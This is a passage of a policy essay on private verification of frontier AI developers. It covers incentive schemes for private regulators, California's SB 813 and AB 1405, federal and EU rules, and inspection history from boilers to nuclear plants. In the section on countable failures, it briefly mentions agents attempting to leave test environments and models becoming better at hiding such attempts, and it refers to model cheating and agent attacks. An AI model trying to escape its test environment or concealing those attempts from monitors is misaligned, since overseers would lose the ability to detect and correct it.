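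The scheme works best when the government can see the outcome. Injuries from drones would show up in the statistics fairly soon, but an AI catastrophe might not happen for decades, so a lax private regulator could keep its licence for years by luck. A government that waited for the catastrophe would act too late. It would have to judge private regulators by something it can observe sooner, such as test scores or minor incidents. The validity of those measures would matter as much as it does in any other audit.

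### How to reward a private regulator

Paying private regulators for each violation they catch can make them worse at their job. Bova, Di Stefano and Han showed this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt the most successful strategies. The players are AI companies, which can develop their systems safely or recklessly, and private regulators, which can invest in better ways of detecting recklessness or save the money.

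Bova and colleagues compared two ways for a government to reward private regulators. "Bounty incentives" pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. "Vigilant incentives" pay it unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Bounties fail because companies learn to adapt to how closely their regulator is looking, so Bova and colleagues recommend vigilant incentives.

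A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Good detection methods cost a regulator $1 million and catch 80 per cent of reckless companies, while poor methods cost nothing and catch 20 per cent. The reward is $5 million. Companies notice which methods their regulator uses and behave safely only if the methods are good. If the regulator misses a violation, the government later discovers it with probability d.

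| | Good methods | Poor methods |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Develops safely | Cuts corners |
| Regulator's profit with a bounty | −$1 million | 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million |
| Regulator's profit with a vigilant incentive | $5 million − $1 million = $4 million | $5 million − (0.8 × d × $5 million) |

With a bounty, the good regulator loses money because its clients develop safely and it has nobody to catch. Doubling the bounty to $10 million makes this worse, since the poor regulator's profit doubles and the good one still earns nothing. With a vigilant incentive, good methods pay better as long as d is above 25 per cent. Safe development is then stable, because a regulator that adopted worse methods would soon have reckless clients and would probably lose its reward.

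The condition on d is hard to meet because the government needs its own way of finding what private regulators miss. In Gujarat, for example, engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings. If the government cannot find at least a quarter of the missed violations in this example, vigilant incentives reward laziness as well. The model also assumes that the government pays the regulators. If companies pay them, as Clark and Hadfield envisage, the threat of losing a licence would have to give regulators the incentive to be vigilant.

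### Legal protection in return for a check

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government authorises and supervises. The body would check that the developer meets a heightened standard of care and certify it. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not bring tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) against the developer.

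For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to plan a fraud, the victims could still sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would apparently not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. It also would not block civil rights or consumer protection claims.

Ball wants the private bodies to examine whole companies, because models change almost weekly and rules that apply only to models above a technical threshold soon become outdated. He also wants the government to authorise several bodies that would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Private governance would also have to compete with ordinary law, because developers could stay out.

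Whether the bargain is good for the public depends on how strict the check is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful developer expects to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims and could meet the standard for $5 million. It would join and save $25 million. A careless developer expects to pay $60 million but would need $80 million to meet the standard, so it would stay out, and the scheme would not change the behavior of the company that most needed it.

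Suppose instead that the check is lax, and the careless developer can pass for $10 million without making any meaningful changes. It joins and saves $50 million, twice as much as the careful developer. Its victims lose $60 million a year in compensation, and it has less reason to become careful than before. Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". They would have to work well, because the careless developer gains the most from a lenient certifier and could afford to pay it a lot.

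The bargain may also be too weak to attract developers. American law already makes it hard to hold them liable, and a developer that expects few successful claims will not give up much for protection from them.

Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). In the version that Fathom (2026) praises, the government sets one public standard and licenses competing IVOs to check whether developers meet it. The IVOs can improve their methods without waiting for a new statute, and the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proves unreliable in practice. This is close to Clark and Hadfield's market, though a legislature can make the check compulsory or voluntary. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, so his proposal and Fathom's are not independent endorsements of the idea.

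### What happened to California's SB 813

California was the first American state to turn the IVO model into law, with SB 813. The bill originally required occupational therapists to keep patients' records for ten years instead of seven, but legislators replaced the whole text. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions, which show how much of the original IVO model legislators removed.

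In the first AI version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan for dealing with serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape from their developers. A designated organization could have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate of any model that stopped meeting the organization's requirements.

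The certificate would have helped developers in court. Suppose a model's bad advice causes a factory fire and the owner sues the developer. The first AI version gave the developer an affirmative defence, so it could escape liability by showing that the model was certified at the time of the fire. Ball's proposal was narrower, because it covered only misuse by customers. The next version offered only a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the factory owner proved otherwise. This would have helped the developer much less, because someone who alleges carelessness usually has to prove it anyway.

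Later versions dropped the presumption too, and renamed the private bodies IVOs. They replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, then replaced the commission with the existing Government Operations Agency. The Senate approved the final text 37–0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. An applicant must show that it has qualified staff and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must also consider whether the applicant can assess a system's risks, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions independently of the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. An IVO could lose its designation for reasons that include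 misleading the agency, keeping poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

Developers do not have to use an IVO. The law says that nobody needs an audit to develop, sell or run an AI system in California, and that a designation is not a state endorsement of any model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

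A small part of the legal protection survived. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, finds the meaning unclear but suggests a court might treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. The clause applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so a developer could cite one that went badly, though the other side would presumably ask to see the report.

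SB 813 gives the public little information about any particular model. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, its governance and any changes in funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security matters if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require anyone to publish what an IVO found at a developer, so a rival or a customer may learn that a verifier is good but not what it concluded.

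### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. While SB 813 creates a voluntary distinction for expert auditors, AB 1405 sets minimum rules for everyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California. From 1 January 2029, it will be illegal to offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register or refer them to the attorney general.

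Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They must turn down an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Each report must describe the audit's limits, the deficiencies found and how to remedy them, but the auditor delivers the report to the audited company.

The rule on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends. The rule is stricter for people moving from a developer to an audit firm. Mondaq reports that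 firms may not assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months.

Legislators also changed how the two laws define an audit. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition covers checks of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find those controls in good order at a company whose model is dangerous. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens may not count as a covered audit, in which case an unregistered evaluator could still run it.

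California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that running the register under a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. This is small compared with what a leading developer spends, but the agency will need people who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, and AI companies will be trying to hire the same people.

### From voluntary to compulsory in ten weeks

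On 18 September, after attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had alarmed the public, Newsom signed an order that brought the two laws' deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for advice on whether IVOs should work inside AI companies and verify their safety frameworks. A 2025 law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish these frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for what counts as such an incident.

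The advice came on 18 November, in an 85-page report that four outside experts, including Hadfield, helped prepare. It recommends compulsory independent testing at every stage from training to release, with the state setting baseline standards (official summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), one concern in the report is that auditors should assess risks accurately and not just perform "regulatory theater".

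CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the recommendations, California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would only consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. State assignment may be the most valuable recommendation in the report, because random assignment by the state was part of what worked in Gujarat.

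The report also suggests funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge would hardly matter if audits were compulsory, but in a voluntary system it would tax only the developers that agreed to be audited.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Newsom's term was ending. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He singled out incident reporting and shutdown powers in his statement to CalMatters.

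### Other laws, bills and promises

Illinois has already made audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for the whole United States. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that under the draft, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have been audited twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have certified the IVOs doing the audits. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for at least three years. Trade unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours.

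The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It sets stricter duties for larger developers, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom says the bill holds developers and IVOs to the same standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", but wants the government to have more ways to make a developer close a gap before a catastrophe is imminent.

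Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and contemporaneous records (those a company makes as events happen). The lack of such records matters because an auditor who visits twice a year depends on what the developer wrote down in between, and a developer that kept no log of a test can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over.

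In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

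The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing their own models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any. The second exception may be easy to use while there are so few evaluators.

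The White House accord is the loosest of these arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a promise that the companies would adopt internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee on safety. As the Associated Press reported, the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

| | Compulsory? | Who chooses the verifier | Access | Publication | Penalty |
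|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Registration is, for auditors from 2029; audits are not | The developer | SB 813 creates no right of access | IVOs report on themselves; audit reports go to the developer | Auditors can lose their status; a developer that refuses an audit faces none |
| California's November report (recommendations) | Yes | Perhaps state officials | Testing from training to release | Developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI research | IVOs can lose their licence; the state can shut down a model in an emergency |
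| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with more duties for larger developers | Presumably the developer, from competing licensed IVOs | Developers must submit to an IVO's review | Developers publish information about their models | IVOs can lose their licence; the government can step in when a catastrophe is imminent |
| EU code of practice (in force) | Signing is optional; the AI Act behind it is binding | The developer | Enough for the test, which may include a model's reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | Summaries where these help to reduce risk; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
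| White House accord (signed) | No | The company | OpenAI counts its November agreements as compliance | Those agreements let OpenAI request cuts | None that a court can enforce |

Developers still choose their own verifier almost everywhere, and making the audit compulsory does not by itself change that.

### Is private verification fast and expert enough?

Supporters of private verifiers say that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He is probably right about testing methods. METR's tasks became too easy for the best models within a couple of years, and a law that required them would now be useless.

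A licensing scheme is slow to start. Even after Newsom's order, California's agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria, and applicants will then need time to apply. Meanwhile, METR and Apollo Research already work inside AI companies without a licence. Private verifiers can revise a test quickly, but a government still has to decide who may be a verifier, and it can't judge verifiers without keeping up with their methods.

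The argument from expertise has the same weakness. A government that knows little about AI can hire people who know more, but it then has to judge which of them are good. California will ask each applicant to propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could examine the same model and get results that differ as widely as METR's own figures did over cheating. Developers could then pick the more lenient IVO, and competition has lowered verifiers' standards in other industries. The agency will have to prevent this. According to the calculation about vigilant incentives, it could do so only by finding a fair share of what the verifiers missed, which would require a good deal of expertise of its own.

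Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade association, opposed both California bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar purposes elsewhere. A developer that sells worldwide could still face different audits in California, Illinois and Europe.

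### Who volunteers?

Critics of voluntary schemes expect them to attract only developers with little to hide. Meta's refusal to sign the European code in 2025 gives this view some support. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but a Californian developer that declines an IVO's audit has no equivalent duty.

A good counterargument is that if the safest developers have themselves checked and publish the results, buyers may assume that the rest are worse than average. The best of the rest then has a reason to be checked too, and so on, until only the worst developer stays out and everybody can infer that it is the worst. Investors could add to the pressure. Mondaq's lawyers advise them to ask whether an AI company has had a covered audit, what it found and what the company did about the problems.

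Market pressure works only if buyers can see and understand the audit results. California's laws let the developer keep its report private, and a developer can truthfully say it has been audited even if the audit went badly. Buyers also care more about what a model can do for them than about a small chance that it helps a stranger build a weapon. Market pressure may therefore improve reliability and data security, which customers pay for directly, more than it reduces the catastrophic risks that most of these laws address.

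### How much protection should a check buy?

Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers legal protection well before audits were good enough to justify it. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, the only kinds feasible so far, depend on the developer not deceiving the auditor. A full defence in court based on such an audit would therefore have protected dishonest developers as well as honest ones, unless the law made an exception for fraud.

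Supporters could reply that few developers will volunteer without some reward, and that a weak check of many companies may be better than a thorough check of none. They have a point, but the reward could increase with the thoroughness of the check. An AAL-1 audit might count only as evidence, as it does in the final version of SB 813, while a presumption of reasonable care could require an AAL-3 audit, in which the auditor can investigate whatever she likes. A legislature could also cancel the protection if the developer withheld evidence, which would give the developer a reason to open its files.

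Compulsory audits avoid this bargain, because a developer that must have an audit does not need a reward for it, but they create a shortage of auditors. Suppose five developers each need two audits a year, as the June draft would have required, and each audit takes as much work as Apollo's at OpenAI, where six people are to spend four months. The ten audits would keep 20 people busy all year. Because Apollo is examining only four claims about one kind of risk, an audit of a whole company would take several times as many people, and most of the people capable of it work for AI developers.

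## Where private verification has worked

Legislators who require private audits of AI companies hope the audits will make AI safer. Private inspectors have a good record with steam boilers, electrical goods and nuclear reactors, although technology and public rules were also changing and may explain part of that record.

### Steam boilers

During the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two occasionally, and many people considered explosions acts of God. In 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamer Sultana exploded, and more than 1,800 people died.

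The next year, members of a science discussion club founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected its customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one failed. Munich Re, whose group now includes the company, says the founders considered the insurance secondary. The insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspections and gave the company a reason to inspect carefully, because it would pay for its inspectors' mistakes.

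As an invented example, suppose an explosion costs the insurer $10,000, and each year 10 in 10,000 neglected boilers explode but only 3 in 10,000 inspected ones. Inspection reduces the expected claims on each boiler from $10 a year to $3, so the insurer gains as long as inspections cost less than $7 per boiler per year. An inspector who was paid per visit and sold no insurance would lose nothing directly if the boiler exploded.

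The company had 2,500 boilers in its care in 1869, according to a report reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. One of them, in Providence, had been slightly damaged that month. An inspector went there at once, and the company paid for the repair.

German boiler owners also combined inspection with insurance. In January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing one man and injuring four others. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the explosion to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. A year later, owners in the region pooled their money and founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers. Membership was voluntary. The society's first inspector wrote that some owners awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor", according to the German website Meile der Innovationen.

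Owners in other cities formed similar associations, which grew into the TÜV (German initials for "technical inspection association"). The associations did so well that the authorities gave up their own inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*.

TÜV Rheinland, one of the modern inspection companies, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among about 140,000 boilers twenty years later. The rate fell from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. The old rate would have produced about 42 explosions in the later year, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

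These figures are still weak evidence that inspection prevented explosions. TÜV Rheinland has an interest in making inspection look effective and may have chosen two flattering years. Inspection began well before 1879, so the figures do not compare boilers before and after it. They also do not separate inspected boilers from uninspected ones. DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* points out that early boilers had much poorer steel, riveting and welding than modern ones. Better manufacturing would probably have made explosions rarer even without inspectors.

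### Underwriters Laboratories

Products like light switches, unlike boilers, are too numerous to inspect individually, so Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tested a sample and then checked that the goods leaving the factory still matched it.

The electrical engineer William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, a year after inspecting wiring at the Chicago world's fair, where many of the installations were new and dangerous. He had backing from fire insurers, who had to pay when a faulty appliance burned down a building.

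*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains why insurers often have more reason than householders to pay for fire safety. Suppose a safer switch costs an extra $2 and prevents, on average, $1 of damage to the buyer's house and $3 to the neighbours' houses. A selfish buyer will choose the cheaper switch. An insurer that covers the whole street saves $4, so it has reason to insist on the safer one.

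UL's first written standard was for fire doors covered in tin, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. With a written standard, manufacturers could learn what their product had to do before they submitted it. UL later labeled approved goods. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the labels partly to a 1903 fire, after which Merrill was apparently struck by how easily companies could sell bogus fire equipment.

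*Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill described how UL's labels worked. He called it a fallacy to judge everything a factory made by tests on a sample. By then 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and only goods that matched the tested sample received a label. In some industries UL also collected goods that had been in use for months or years, tested them again and scored their defects.

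Manufacturers paid Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for tests and labels, much as AI developers pay many of their evaluators. In Gujarat this arrangement corrupted the auditors. UL differed because the insurers behind it lost money if a dangerous product got a label, and because a council of 22 experts, including a federal official, had to approve its reports.

A manufacturer whose product failed testing by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) could not use the UL label, but UL could not stop it from selling the product. The label mattered because insurers gave credit for approved equipment, and many American electrical and building codes came to require equipment that a recognised laboratory had listed. Large retailers also often refuse to stock appliances without such a mark. The federal workplace safety agency now decides which laboratories may certify equipment for workplaces, and UL is only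 one of them.

UL issued about 40 million labels in the year before Merrill's speech, compared with a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier. This growth shows that manufacturers wanted the label, but not that it prevented fires. The defect scores would be better evidence because they measured how products held up in use, but the speech included no figures from them. The label also covered less than buyers may have thought. An introduction to Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) warns that the label shows an appliance has met fire safety standards but does not guarantee that the appliance works.

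### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to police itself as well. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists of their own executives.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. Rees conducted well over 100 interviews and found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling, with each company behaving like an "island unto itself". After the accident, the companies understood that another one at the worst-run plant could turn the public against every plant, which made them hostages of each other. They needed the plants checked because they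 did not trust each other to run reactors safely.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked at INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It looked at maintenance, training and safety culture, watched staff respond to problems in a simulator, and used measures such as workers' radiation exposure. Every site had a full inspection every two years.

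The companies paid INPO according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its inspectors could be as skilled as the people they inspected.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

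Grades also affected insurance. The companies insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. It could look at the grades but not keep copies, and it charged plants with good grades less. No company ever left INPO. A company that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

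This insurer covered the companies' own losses, such as damaged equipment and lost electricity. The insurers that covered harm to other people did not receive INPO's reports, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The difference matters less for reactors than it would for AI, because a meltdown usually ruins the plant as well, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen may leave its developer's property undamaged.

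### Peach Bottom and the regulator

INPO has no legal authority over the plants. That belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them and can shut them down.

The difference mattered at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company did not do enough. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but the NRC's account cites its earlier assessment of the plant and "other pertinent information".

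INPO had more influence over what happened next. In January 1988 its president wrote to Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom's history and recommended changes. An executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin 1988). A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The other companies could see that ignoring INPO's criticism was dangerous, although reaching this point at Peach Bottom had taken more than two years and a government order.

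INPO keeps its reports from the public because it thinks publishing them would make staff less candid and companies defensive. The NRC's inspectors at each plant have to read the reports, but in 1991 they could not keep copies or use them to justify regulatory action. GAO found no sign that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at that time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar.

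The public also lost some information. The NRC normally published about 90 safety notices a year, but over two years it dropped about a dozen because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that it publish them anyway. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It accused the NRC of shielding INPO's reports from scrutiny and failing to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

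INPO's main relying parties were therefore the companies and their insurer. Citizens who distrusted the industry had to rely on the NRC.

### Did the inspectors cause the improvement?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor's annual output had risen from about 63 per cent of its maximum to about 91 per cent. He said automatic emergency shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

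The NRC was also changing over the same period. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* traces the federal rules introduced after the accident, up to 1985. The companies had a commercial motive too, since a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. Rees's interviews can show that managers took INPO seriously, but not how safe the plants would have been with the NRC alone.

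Neither the NRC nor INPO caught everything. In February 2002, a very large hole turned up in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A member of Congress complained at a House hearing that the NRC had until then given the plant a "green" finding in every area. INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades when the hole was found.

Evidence from offshore drilling suggests that technology is not the whole explanation. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies drilled in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. The American Petroleum Institute was both the American industry's main standard-setter and its chief lobbyist, and company representatives told the commission that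 the institute's standards had sunk to a level almost any operator could meet. By contrast, INPO's chief executive said that INPO could not legally lobby for nuclear power.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, gives insurers much of the credit for improving safety in several industries. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines were also improving, and the change began with a law, so this case supports combining insurance with public rules.

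Technology and inspection also partly overlap as explanations. According to Munich Re, Hartford's standards became specifications for designing and building boilers, so inspectors may have been responsible for some of the better boilers. The strongest evidence that honest inspection can change behaviour is still the randomised experiment in Gujarat, where a regulator also backed the auditors.

### What these industries had that AI lacks

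The table compares the conditions that helped inspectors in the three industries with the position of leading AI developers in late 2026.

| Condition | Boilers | UL | INPO | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that inspectors can count | Explosions and worn parts | Failed tests and defects in used goods | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure | For small failures only |
| A payer that suffers if the check is wrong | The insurer or the owners' society | Fire insurers, though manufacturers paid fees | The operators and their mutual insurer | Rarely |
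| A sanction outside the verifier's hands | Partly | Building codes, insurers, retailers | The NRC's power to close plants | In the EU, but hardly in the United States |
| Repeat inspection | Regular visits | Factory visits and retests | Every two years | Just beginning |

Inspectors can learn from their mistakes when failures are frequent. At the German explosion rate of 1879, an insurer with 2,500 boilers could expect seven or eight explosions in ten years. If careless inspections tripled the rate, the insurer would have to pay for more than 20 and would surely notice. Experience with frequent failures may not help an inspector with rare ones. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* reports that a mining dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed hundreds of people soon after TÜV Süd had inspected it.

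Nuclear accidents were also too rare for any one company to learn from. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report put the rate at one in every 20,000 years. Even at the insurers' rate, the average company, which had four reactors, would have had one serious incident per century. INPO therefore tracked smaller, more frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns.

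AI inspectors could do the same, for example by counting how often agents try to leave a test environment. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. But METR's warning about misconduct applies to these counts too, since a falling count might only mean models had become better at hiding their attempts.

AI does worse on the second condition. Trout reported that in January 2026 insurers were unwilling to cover AI catastrophes explicitly, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for much smaller harms. He suggests that developers form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. AI developers have a similar motive, because the attack on Hugging Face led to new orders and proposals that affect all of them. But the nuclear companies mostly served separate regions, used similar technology and had few secrets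 from each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to let a rival's engineers see how their models work.

An insurer with money at stake may also protect itself in ways that make nobody safer. Trout describes cyber insurers that supplied lawyers after an attack. The lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurer had to pay but left the victim knowing less about how to prevent another attack.

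The third condition matters less when the verifier bears the loss. Hartford could both inspect boilers and decide whom to insure because it paid for the explosions. AI evaluators do not pay for accidents, so they depend more on others to act. The EU can fine developers under the AI Act, but American developers need no licence to run a model, so no regulator can withdraw one. If METR found problems as serious as Peach Bottom's at an AI company, it could publish its objections, subject to the company's redaction rights, but it would rely on customers or politicians to act on them.

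Of the four conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the fourth, now that METR has an ongoing presence inside Anthropic. Most other arrangements are short, even though AI products change constantly. UL needed inspectors at 1,000 factories to confirm that goods still matched the sample it had tested. Cryptographic checks could eventually confirm that an AI product still matches the version that was evaluated.

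## How private verifiers gain power over their regulators

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held fewer special inspections because INPO was doing something similar, it saved public money and may have done no harm. But an authority that makes many such cuts may no longer be able to manage without the private inspector, or tell when the inspector is wrong. American financial regulators went much further when they wrote private agencies' credit ratings into their rules, as did the Federal Aviation Administration when it let Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft.

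### What counts as regulatory capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that the rules mainly serve its interests. One of his examples was licences to practise a trade, which keep out newcomers who would compete with existing members. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

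Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too easily. They define capture as occurring when an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift, not just that it gained from it, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

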